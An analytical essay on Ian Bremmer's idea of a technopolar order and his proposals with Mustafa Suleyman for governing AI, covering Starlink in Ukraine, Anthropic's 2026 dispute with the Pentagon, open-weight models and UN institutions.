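# Ian Bremmer on AI, the power of technology companies and global governance

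## What Bremmer means by a technopolar order

Ian Bremmer is an American political scientist who founded Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, in 1998, and later GZERO Media, a publisher of news and commentary on world affairs. He also writes a column for *Time* and teaches applied geopolitics at Columbia University, according to the author's note to *The Politics, and Geopolitics, of Artificial Intelligence*. Many readers first met his work through the "G-Zero", his name for a world in which no country or group of countries is both willing and able to lead. Since 2021 he has argued that large technology companies are filling part of that gap, and in 2023 he extended the argument to AI in an essay with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. These arguments rest on his idea of a "technopolar" order, in which a few technology companies rival states in geopolitical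 influence.

### The argument of 2021

Bremmer introduced the term in "The Technopolar Moment", an essay in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2021. The term plays on "unipolar", "bipolar" and "multipolar", which scholars use to describe the distribution of power among countries. In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (2021), a short talk on the essay, Bremmer said that technology companies are now geopolitical actors themselves, so a map of the world's powers that shows only countries is incomplete.

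Bremmer argues that governments make the laws of the physical world, while technology companies have final authority in what he calls digital space. According to GZERO Media's *The next great game*, which covers a speech he gave that December, the companies define the boundaries of that space, the algorithms that run in it, and the terms and conditions for using it.

Bremmer acknowledges that rich companies have pushed governments around before. His own summary of the essay, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, mentions the East India Company, IG Farben and J. P. Morgan. He thinks two things set the technology giants apart. First, they built a space of their own, whereas the older companies worked in physical space and through governments. Second, they supply a very wide range of what a modern society needs to run: payments, cloud computing, logistics, communications and, increasingly,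 security. He points out that when Russian hackers broke into US government agencies in 2020, Microsoft caught them before the National Security Agency did.

Bremmer sorts technology companies and their founders into three kinds. He also sketches three futures, each roughly what would happen if one of those kinds prevailed.

| Kind | What it wants from states | Examples Bremmer has given | The matching future |
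|---|---|---|---|
| Globalists | To be left alone, so as to sell everywhere | Apple, Tesla | Companies take control of digital space from governments and operate as a global force |
| National champions | Contracts and protection, in return for serving the home state | Microsoft, Palantir | The internet breaks up along national lines and companies serve their governments |
| Techno-utopians | To outgrow them | Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Peter Thiel | State dominance ends and a technical elite provides the public goods |

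Stripped down, the argument has three premises:

1. Technology companies make and enforce the rules of digital space.
2. States depend on infrastructure that these companies own and control.
3. Anyone who makes the rules of a realm, and controls what others need to function, holds a form of sovereignty.

Bremmer concludes from these premises that we should think of the biggest technology companies as similar to states. The first two premises are mostly true, but the third is problematic.

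His main evidence for the first is what happened after January 6, 2021, when a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. Facebook and Twitter threw Trump off their platforms. PayPal, Stripe and Shopify cut him off too, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that the rioters had used. No government told them to. This is good evidence that the companies make and enforce their own rules, but weaker evidence that nobody can overrule them. They expelled a president with two weeks left in office, when they had about the least to lose by doing it. In January 2025, with Trump back in power, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the ban.

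Europe has also written rules for the same space. When Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the European commissioner Thierry Breton told him publicly that "the bird will fly by our rules", and Musk did not argue. Bremmer thinks Europe's digital laws have done little to reduce the companies' control. That fairly describes daily life online, where the companies still decide nearly everything, though within limits that a determined government can change.

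### Starlink and the question of dependence

Bremmer's recurring example for the second premise is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX. He opens *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), his follow-up in *Foreign Affairs*, with this example. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and attacked its communications. Within days, SpaceX had thousands of Starlink terminals in the country and was providing the service free. Months later, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea so that sea drones could strike Russian naval ships there. Musk cited the danger of escalation and refused, despite pleas from the Pentagon. Bremmer writes that an "unelected, unaccountable private citizen had unilaterally thwarted a military operation".

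Bremmer's wording, that Musk declined to extend the service, is more accurate than the version most people heard. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk gave the impression that Musk had switched off working coverage to stop the attack, and Isaacson had to retract that. The *Washington Post*, which had printed an extract, ran a correction that Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia* quotes in full. According to the correction, Musk had already blocked coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast, and when the Ukrainians discovered this and asked him to activate it, he refused.

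Bremmer was one of the first sources for the story about Musk and Starlink in Crimea. In October 2022 he wrote in a newsletter to clients that Musk had told him he refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink there, as Vice reported at the time. Bremmer also wrote that Musk had described a recent conversation with Vladimir Putin about the war. Musk denied this and said he had spoken to Putin only once, some 18 months earlier, about space, according to Fortune (2022). He later confirmed that he had refused the Crimea request.

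Bremmer leaves out American law. In September 2023 Musk told an audience in Los Angeles that US sanctions covered Crimea and that SpaceX could not turn on a connection there without explicit government approval. He added that he would have done it if the president had directed him to, the Kyiv Independent reported. If that is right, US sanctions helped to keep the service off, and the president could have had it turned on. The Pentagon may well have pleaded with Musk, but that is different from ordering him to act. Musk has an obvious interest in the sanctions explanation, and he also said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", as Fortune (2023) recorded. Still, "unilaterally" is a stronger word than the evidence supports.

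Stronger evidence for Bremmer's argument appeared two months after his essay. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people familiar with the order, that Musk had told a SpaceX engineer in September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage over parts of the Kherson region while Ukrainian forces were trying to retake it. Surveillance drones went dark and artillery units that used Starlink for aiming lost their guidance, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). If the sources are right, Musk cut off a service that an army was using in battle, whereas in Crimea he declined to add one.

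The dependence is real but uneven. Ukraine was at war, with damaged networks and no substitute for Starlink, while the United States licenses SpaceX, buys from it and can give it orders. Starlink most clearly shows the power of an American company over a foreign country.

### Force, territory and law

The Harvard political scientist Stephen Walt answered Bremmer in *Foreign Policy* within a month, and his is still the strongest objection. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reprints his main points. Walt argues that states hold the legitimate use of force, and that citizens in nearly every country fight when their state goes to war. In an emergency, people turn to the government and not to Tim Cook, the head of Apple. The companies' own privileges come from governments, including limited liability and the US law that shields platforms from lawsuits over what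 their users post. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not buy the chips it needed because a government blocked the sales. Walt also wrote that "Physical space is essential; digital space is optional," a line that Clifford highlights in *The State vs Big Tech vs Blockchains*.

That last line is slightly out of date, because a hospital or a ministry can no longer treat its cloud provider as optional, but the rest still holds.

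Bremmer had conceded much of it in advance. In his 2021 summary he called corporations creations of the state, and noted that servers, data centres, money and staff all sit in territory that some government controls. He replies that having this control doesn't make a government able and willing to use it, and that this varies from country to country. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens his thesis. If the companies' authority lasts only as long as governments choose not to use their own, then it is power rather than "sovereignty", which normally means that there is no higher authority.

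China is the hardest case for Bremmer's argument. In his 2021 essay, he named Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent alongside the American giants as companies that had taken over functions of the state. Yet Beijing had begun its crackdown on Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2020. By 2025 Bremmer was writing that even China's largest technology companies "serve at the pleasure of President Xi Jinping".

Washington has overridden its own companies as well. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, made this point in late 2022 in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*. The Commerce Department had just restricted sales of advanced chips to China, even though the order hurt firms that Bremmer would class as globalists, including Apple and Intel. Drezner saw this as ordinary great-power politics in a new setting. He added that Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had made a case similar to Bremmer's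 about multinational corporations half a century earlier, and that decades of later scholarship showed world politics had not been transformed.

Some of Drezner's evidence has not held up. He cited Meta's collapsing share price and Musk's struggles at Twitter, but Mark Zuckerberg and Musk were both far more powerful two years later. The chip controls can also be read differently. In *Digital Disintegration*, the political economist Stephen Weymouth treats export controls and bans on foreign platforms as a response by governments to the power that a handful of private firms hold over the inputs to AI. On that reading, states are using such strong measures because the companies have something worth fighting over. Bremmer and Walt can both be partly right, since the companies have a great deal of power but governments that are strong enough and angry enough can still beat them.

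### The revision of 2025

By May 2025 Bremmer acknowledged that none of his three futures had arrived. *The Technopolar Paradox* describes a hybrid order in which a technopolar United States, where private technology leaders increasingly shape national policy, faces a China where the state completely controls digital space. Most other countries have to lean towards one or the other. Europe wants digital independence but has few large technology companies of its own.

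The new element in Bremmer's account is state capture. In 2021 the techno-utopians wanted to make the state obsolete, but he now says that some of them, above all Musk and Thiel, want to take it over. He gives two reasons. First, frontier technologies such as AI, aerospace, biotechnology and quantum computing need state backing to grow, which social media never did, so closeness to Washington became a necessity. Second, some of these men had come to think that democratic government was broken beyond repair and that something like a chief executive should run the country.

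Most of Bremmer's evidence concerns Elon Musk, who spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024. Musk then ran the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team with deep access to federal computer systems, while keeping his companies. Bremmer calls this a "leveraged buyout" of the government. He suggests that Musk may be feeding federal data to his AI company, xAI, but admits there is no way to know.

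The paradox of the title concerns freedom. Early champions of the internet expected it to spread power, but Bremmer thinks it may instead be making concentrated control more effective. He thinks the American and Chinese systems are converging for this reason. The American system runs on market incentives and the Chinese system on political ones, but he says both put efficiency ahead of accountability and control ahead of consent.

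Bremmer presents all this as an update. His summary for GZERO Media, *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, says that the trends he flagged in 2021 have only accelerated. That understates how much his argument has changed. He still observes that private companies hold public power, and he keeps the point about dependence. But the technopolar order got its name from the claim that companies *rival* states, as separate powers with a realm of their own. The 2025 essay replaces this thesis for China, where companies have no such standing. For the United States it changes the mechanism, because American companies have that standing largely through the state they have captured. Spending $300 million to capture the state makes sense only if the state will remain powerful. The new position is much closer to what Drezner had said about the dependence of capital on the state than to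 the essay he was attacking.

It also rests heavily on Musk's position. Bremmer hedged, writing that the alliance between Trump and the technologists was transactional and might fray. Musk left the government at the end of that month and was feuding publicly with Trump within days.

### Anthropic and Washington in 2026

The clearest test so far of a company against a state came the following year, and it involved a company that had not captured the government. In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, became the first developer of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) allowed to run its model on classified US government networks. According to a Hudson Institute analysis, the Pentagon accepted at that point that Claude was not to be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

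The Pentagon then changed its mind. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its dates from the later court opinion. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon shortly afterwards.

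Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different statutes. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The judge wrote of the government's file of reasons: "The record is slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against Anthropic on the second statute, by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to block uses the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. In late November Morse thought the full court would probably rehear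 the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

This episode partly supports Bremmer, though the state still appears stronger than the company. Anthropic told the US military what it could not do with a tool the military wanted, and did not back down. The Pentagon kept using Claude in operations against Iran even after declaring it a risk, so it clearly needed the tool. But the government could also turn to a competitor within hours, which it could not have done if one company had dominated the field, and Anthropic's only recourse was to ask another branch of the same state for protection.

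The case is also evidence against the idea that the American and Chinese systems are converging, at least for now. A US court ruled that the executive branch had broken the law by punishing a technology company, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese court doing the same for Alibaba.

A second episode came in June. According to the Hudson analysis, Washington temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, which shocked European governments. The episode drew less attention in the United States than in Europe. Governments that rely on an American model need Washington's permission as well as the company's cooperation.

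Other analysts read the year differently, and some stressed the power of the state. Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution told Bremmer in an interview for GZERO Media (2026) that officials could partly nationalise an AI company that made a misstep, or ruin it by labelling it a supply chain risk. In *Sooner or Later, Anthropic is Likely to Fall in Line* (2026), the Indian think tank Takshashila predicted in March that Anthropic would come to terms with the Pentagon, partly because the US government is too valuable a customer to lose, but the company was still in court eight months later.

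Lindsay Newman of Chatham House came close to Bremmer's 2021 position in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (2026). She argued that private firms are already pursuing global power and that middle-sized countries have arrived late, though she did not think that states had become bystanders. In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that neither organization represents the public and that the remedy is to repair democratic government. Their concern is close to Bremmer's in 2025, but they are more confident that something can be done about it.

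Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, who quotes Bremmer on digital sovereignty, gave perhaps the most careful account of the balance between AI companies and the state in *The AI Balance of Power*. He argues that China has a stable arrangement, with the Communist Party in command, while the United States has no predictable balance, and he takes the Anthropic dispute as proof. US private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The leading laboratories also understand what they are building better than regulators do, so a government may have all the legal power it needs over an AI company but learn too late that it had reason to use it.

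## Why AI is said to outrun the governments that must govern it

Bremmer applied his argument to AI in *The AI power paradox*, an essay that also starts from the worry that governments learn too late. He wrote it with Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, and *Foreign Affairs* published it online in August 2023. The paradox, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argue, is that AI creates problems for policymakers and, because it is "hyper-evolutionary", keeps making those problems harder to solve.

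The paradox Bremmer and Suleyman describe is closer to a feedback loop, since it contains no contradiction. AI improves faster than legislatures can write rules for it. Each advance also moves power from governments to the companies that build the models, so a government that delays regulating AI will be weaker when it tries. Bremmer and Suleyman conclude that if governments do not catch up soon, they may never do so.

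In response, they propose that AI governance be precautionary, agile, inclusive, impermeable and targeted. Each of these five principles addresses a particular feature of the technology, and some are much more convincing than others.

### Harm without a cap

Bremmer and Suleyman see no obvious limit to the damage AI could do. The risks they list range from misinformation and lost jobs to new weapons and accidental wars. The most extreme, which they admit is speculative, is a system that improves and copies itself beyond human control. Constraining AI too tightly would deprive the world of its benefits, but the harm from lax rules could be irreversible. So they want governments to prevent the worst harms rather than respond to them afterwards, and developers to prove that a system is safe "above some reasonable threshold".

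Drug companies already face a similar rule, but a drug trial tests one product for a stated use, and a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Much therefore depends on the phrase "reasonable threshold", and Bremmer and Suleyman do not say where the threshold lies or what would count as proof. In *Beyond the Paradox*, a reply to each of their principles, One World Trust supports the rule but concedes that it may raise barriers to entry and so favour the biggest companies.

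In *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, his 2023 summary of the essay for GZERO Media, Bremmer called himself an "AI enthusiast" and said that to him the real catastrophic threat was people using powerful tools for malicious or unintended purposes. He added that experts' disagreement about which risk is worst "doesn't really matter", because we should prepare for the worst anyway. But it matters a lot for what governments should do. They can address misuse by controlling who gets a model after a company builds it, but if the model itself is the danger, somebody may have to stop the company from building it.

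### Speed

Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that the computing power used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for ten years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models. The two figures cover different periods, so they don't strictly conflict, but anyone who projected the higher rate forward would greatly overestimate growth. Over five years, tenfold annual growth multiplies computing power by 100,000, compared with about 3,000 for fivefold growth.

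AI progress has still sped up. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without that ability gained 6 points a year. Bremmer and Suleyman's argument depends only on AI improving faster than lawmakers can act, so a mistake about computing power does little to weaken it.

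They also expected that developers would "soon" build systems able to improve themselves. This was roughly right, since AI models now do much of the coding and some of the research for their successors, though people still direct the work. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Suleyman, who by then ran Microsoft's AI division, called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. Microsoft was still racing to build frontier models at the time. They also forecast that models with more than 100 trillion parameters would be viable within five years, a period that ends in 2028.

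Bremmer and Suleyman's principle of agility is meant to address AI's speed. They want institutions that can change their rules as the technology changes. Their example of the opposite was the EU's AI Act, which they expected to apply in full only from 2026. Most of its rules took effect in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. But an amending law adopted that May had postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and the Act will not take full effect until August 2028, seven years after the European Commission proposed it. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies could use to show compliance weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard.

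The EU's delay looks like excellent evidence for the paradox, though slowness may explain only part of it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it had fully taken effect. If so, the EU partly chose the delay. The amendment is also an example of agile governance, because the EU saw that its timetable wasn't working and changed it, but the same agility lets a government loosen rules as quickly as it tightens them.

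The American record is even harder to blame on AI's speed. In December 2023 Bremmer and Suleyman restated their case in *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D. They wrote that regulation in the United States was "a question of when, not if", and a rare instance of bipartisan consensus. This was probably their worst forecast. Birhane and colleagues list an executive order from the current administration that bans AI regulation by the states. The paradox describes governments that try to regulate and can't keep up, so it doesn't cover a government that forbids others to regulate, and more agile institutions would not fix that problem.

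### Private control

Bremmer and Suleyman argue that, outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do, who can use them and where, and that only these companies understand most of what they are building. They therefore propose inclusion, the boldest of their five principles, under which AI companies would attend international summits and sign international agreements alongside states. The companies would not have the same rights as states. States would keep a final veto over policy, and some matters would stay with governments alone. Trade unions, scientists and civil society groups would also have seats.

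Later evidence supports the premise about private control. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. Probably no one could write sensible rules for these systems without talking to the people who make them.

Bremmer and Suleyman want to invite AI developers into rule-making "from the outset". The danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends policy to its own advantage at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how this happens in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions policymakers take up, and no other channel came up as often. Developers involved from the outset would be present when the agenda is set.

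Europe tried something like this when it involved industry in drafting the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models. Birhane and colleagues report that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. They also found 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles, most often through the framing of public debate and through breaches or contentious readings of existing law. They note that their study does not measure how much capture there is, and a count based on news stories could not provide that measure.

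Bremmer and Suleyman anticipated the objection, writing that governments must guard against capture and pointing to the veto. Saying that governments must guard against capture restates the problem. The veto is a real safeguard against bad rules that companies have pushed through, but it doesn't help when nobody proposes a good rule, and the experts in the interviews worried mainly about weak regulation or none. It also assumes that the state holding the veto is independent of the companies. By 2025, Bremmer was describing a "frightening fusion" of the two in the subtitle of his follow-up essay, as GZERO Media noted.

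They could have argued more modestly that governments need to learn from AI companies and bind them to rules. Neither requires the companies to sign treaties. Banks follow rules they never signed, and supervisors can still inspect their books.

Both authors had a stake in the argument. Suleyman ran an AI company, Inflection, while arguing that such companies should take part in governing AI, and the essay discloses his role there. Microsoft had invested in Inflection's $1.3 billion funding round that year, according to CRN's *Microsoft Hires Multiple Inflection AI Leaders*. It hired Suleyman in March 2024, when its chief executive announced that he would lead a new organisation called Microsoft AI (Nadella (2024), in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*).

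Bremmer's connection to Microsoft dates back to at least 2020, when GZERO Media and Microsoft launched Global Stage, a series of discussions on world affairs. In January 2023, seven months before the essay came out, GZERO Media's sponsored post *Thursday, Jan. 19* advertised a Global Stage event at Davos on the risks and rewards of AI, with Bremmer and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on the panel. The partnership was still running at Davos in 2026, according to GZERO Media's *Will AI change the balance of power in the world?*. Eurasia Group, which sells advice on political risk, presents the essay as part of its own work on AI in *The Geopolitics of AI* (2023).

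There is no evidence that Microsoft shaped the argument. Bremmer had been comparing technology companies to states since 2021, and he and Suleyman called for measures that AI companies tend to dislike, including legally binding regulation and audits with direct access to their models. But the essay never mentions Microsoft, and readers weighing a proposal to give AI companies a place in diplomacy would have wanted to know.

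In September 2026 Suleyman was still looking to the companies to act, telling *Fortune* that the top laboratories should coordinate on safety, which would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are (Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*). Disclosure would help reduce the ignorance that he and Bremmer complained of, but in 2023 they also wrote that voluntary pledges were "no substitute" for law.

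### Easy copying

A trained model is a set of files that people can copy for almost nothing. Meta's Llama-1 leaked online within days of its debut in 2023. Bremmer and Suleyman predicted that open versions of future language models would probably appear two or three years after the leading laboratories had spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing them.

They were far too cautious. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. Other estimates are longer:

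- The British government's AI institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The difference may mean that public tests flatter open models, since developers can train on the questions.
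- The longest estimate, in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, is 6 to 18 months.

Even 18 months is shorter than the shortest lag that Bremmer and Suleyman expected.

The error makes their concern more pressing. Semafor notes that users can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that one such model, GLM 5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

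Bremmer and Suleyman argue that AI governance must be impermeable because a single dangerous system could get out and spread. In their view, safety therefore depends on the worst-governed country, company or model. They contrast this with climate change, where each country's emissions cuts help whatever the others do. If they are right, there is "little use" in regulating AI in some countries and not in others. The rules would have to cover the whole world and the whole supply chain, from chips to end users, and countries would have to find the system easy to join and hard to leave.

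However, the minimum is too strict a model. Suppose that ten developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of releasing a catastrophic system in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If good regulation removes the danger from five of them and the other five don't change, the chance falls to about 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and 10 percent would still be terrible, but regulating half the developers would have removed nearly half the risk. Partial coverage also gives everyone else time to prepare for open models with a dangerous ability while only a few closed models have it. A lag of four months leaves much less time than a lag of three years, and this is the best reason to worry about the forecast that Bremmer and Suleyman got wrong.

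### Generality

The last feature is that one system can do many things. Bremmer and Suleyman point out that an AI application built to diagnose diseases might be able to create one, and that software that drives cars can also drive tanks. No single rule can deal with all of this, so they want targeted tools. Regulators would keep a running catalogue of AI's possible effects and match a remedy to each. The remedy might be controls on chip sales, limits on data collection, or only voluntary guidance.

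This is sensible but not new. The European Commission had already proposed sorting AI systems by risk in 2021. "An AI Oversight", a published letter about the essay, objected that Bremmer and Suleyman had ignored years of existing AI policy. That is a little unfair, since they discuss the EU's draft law, Britain's voluntary approach and the G7's "Hiroshima process". But they call the efforts so far inadequate and recommend "starting from scratch". They also never mention the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019, or the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021.

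One World Trust, which had set out similar principles of its own, describes agility and inclusion as already widely accepted. It says that precaution is often missing from documents like the OECD's and UNESCO's, and that impermeability is uncommon in the literature. Precaution and impermeability were therefore the newer principles, and they also require the most from governments.

### "Too powerful to pause"

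In March 2023, an open letter from AI researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Bremmer and Suleyman thought this unrealistic and explained why in a section of their essay headed "Too powerful to pause".

Bremmer and Suleyman argue that the US and Chinese governments both believe whoever leads in AI will have a decisive military and economic advantage for decades. Each therefore fears the other's lead more than anything the technology itself might do, and neither trusts the other to stop. Both see a pause as "foolish unilateral disarmament", so they speed up. Bremmer and Suleyman add that governments outside China might not be able to stop even if they wanted to, because private companies control the technology.

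This is hard to fault as a description of 2023, and in 2026 Bremmer still described the "US–China AI space" as having "Zero Trust", according to GZERO Media. But he and Suleyman were reporting how the two governments saw things, "rightly or wrongly", without saying that the governments were right. They also write that uncontained AI would run against every country's national interest, which means that both sides could gain from an agreement, as they could not in a truly zero-sum contest. So the obstacle to a pause is the governments' belief about which danger is greater, and that belief can change.

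The larger difficulty is that the argument against a pause also counts against Bremmer and Suleyman's own proposal. If Washington and Beijing are too suspicious of each other to stop for six months, it is hard to see why they would accept the much greater demands of permanent rules that cover every country and every stage of the supply chain. One World Trust similarly objects that Bremmer and Suleyman call for governance without gaps but do not make clear how to achieve it, and that they propose no overarching treaty to hold the various bodies together. It also wants more attention to Russia and to outliers such as North Korea. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a long book on global AI governance, argues that many actors have power over AI, but they have different kinds of power and may have little incentive to use them towards a common end.

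Bremmer and Suleyman reply that the two governments are rivals, but neither wants criminals, terrorists or anyone else to have AI powerful enough to threaten the authority of states. They could therefore cooperate to slow the spread of such systems while still competing with each other. If someone built an AI that copied itself out of control, they would have even more reason to cooperate. The Cold War offers some support for this, since the United States and the Soviet Union both backed the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while racing to build more of their own.

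That treaty never covered everyone, and a few countries built bombs outside it. It was still useful, partly because bombs are hard to make, but Bremmer and Suleyman themselves stress that AI is far easier to copy. Their reply therefore makes a good case for an agreement between the two leading powers, but a much weaker case for rules with no gaps. It also leaves open what governments should do if the danger comes from the leading models themselves. One World Trust argues that within a few years governments will need the ability to halt AI development, whether or not a pause was realistic in 2023.

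## The institutions Bremmer proposed and what has been built

Bremmer and Suleyman proposed a scientific panel, an arms control arrangement between the United States and China, and a board to deal with crises. They did not propose a body with the power to halt AI development. They called the thinking behind all three proposals "technoprudentialism", which meant finding and limiting AI's risks to global stability without stifling innovation. Three years later, the UN has set up the panel and the United States and China have agreed to talk, but nobody has set up the crisis board.

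### The financial model

"Technoprudentialism" adapts "macroprudential", a word for financial regulation that protects the whole system rather than single banks. Every bank can look sound on its own while the system is fragile. If twenty banks hold the same kind of bond and one gets into trouble and sells, the price falls, the other nineteen banks' bonds lose value, and some of those banks have to sell too. An inspector who examines one bank at a time will miss this risk. AI could create similar risks, for example if hundreds of hospitals and ministries came to rely on one model with a hidden flaw.

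Bremmer and Suleyman's main model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies created in 2009 in response to the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU, along with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. The United States, China and Russia all belong. Under the board's 2012 charter, members look for weaknesses in the financial system, coordinate standards to fix them and review one another's progress.

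The board has almost no power of its own. Its members decide by consensus, and its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. It cannot fine or close a bank, or overrule a government. Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016) noted that the board relies largely on its members to carry out its decisions.

This works tolerably well because the members have power at home. A central banker who agrees to a standard in Basel, where the board has its offices, can then impose it on banks. AI regulators have no such powers in the United States, the country that matters most, so an international board can't do much to coordinate them. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers may give the US government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release. The scheme is voluntary and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to *A summer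 of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). That August, in *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), Bremmer complained that almost nobody is actually governing AI.

The history of the Financial Stability Board is also less encouraging than Bremmer has suggested. In PBS's *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI* (2023), he compared his proposed board to the world's response to the 2008 financial crisis. But the Financial Stability Board did not exist in 2008. Central banks and finance ministries responded to that crisis with money and legal powers that the Financial Stability Board has never had. Its weaker predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, had existed since 1999 and failed to prevent the crisis.

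### A scientific panel

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a scientific body to establish basic facts about AI. Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The AI body would be free from any government's control and would regularly review the state of the technology, forecast where it was heading and consider technical solutions.

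In the PBS interview Suleyman described a much more intrusive panel, with access to all the largest laboratories, that would test and audit their models and tell competitors about the weaknesses it found. The IPCC, by contrast, reviews published research, which works because scientists anywhere can measure the carbon dioxide in the air. Much of what matters about AI happens inside a few companies, so a panel that only reads published work will miss a good deal of it.

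Bremmer soon had a chance to act on the idea through the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, convened in October 2023 to recommend how the world might govern AI. Its 39 members came from governments, universities, civil society and technology companies, and served in a personal capacity. GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* disclosed that Bremmer was a rapporteur, someone who helps write up a body's findings. He also sat on the executive committee with the Spanish official Carme Artigas, the former European lawmaker Marietje Schaake and James Manyika of Google. The four made the case for global governance in *What Global AI Governance Must Do*.

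The final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), made seven recommendations:

1. an international scientific panel on AI
2. a policy dialogue between governments, twice a year
3. an exchange for technical standards
4. a network of centres to build up expertise in countries that lack it
5. a global fund to help those countries get computing power and data
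6. a framework for the data that developers use to train AI
7. a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to hold the rest together

The list includes only one of Bremmer's three institutions, the scientific panel. The advisory body considered an agency that could monitor, verify and enforce, but concluded that the case for one "has not been made thus far" and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. It cited the Financial Stability Board as an example of how to get compliance without treaties, but didn't propose an AI equivalent. The members endorsed the report only as a "majority consensus", so Bremmer may have wanted more than it recommended.

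The advisory body also admitted that governments which wait for a threat to appear may respond too late. It listed signs that might justify a stronger agency, including AI that nobody can control or contain and systems that nobody can trace to an owner. The list is reasonable, but governments are slow to build agencies, and this approach leaves them to start after the signs appear.

Much of the report is instead about sharing the benefits of AI. The advisory body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. Bremmer shared this emphasis. In *Artificial intelligence is rare bright spot for global governance* (2024), he wrote that the UN had "passed the test", because its members had approved the panel in principle that September. He also called AI a rare global issue "whose politics are positive-sum".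 That may be true of sharing AI with poorer countries, but a year earlier he had described the US and Chinese governments as convinced of the opposite.

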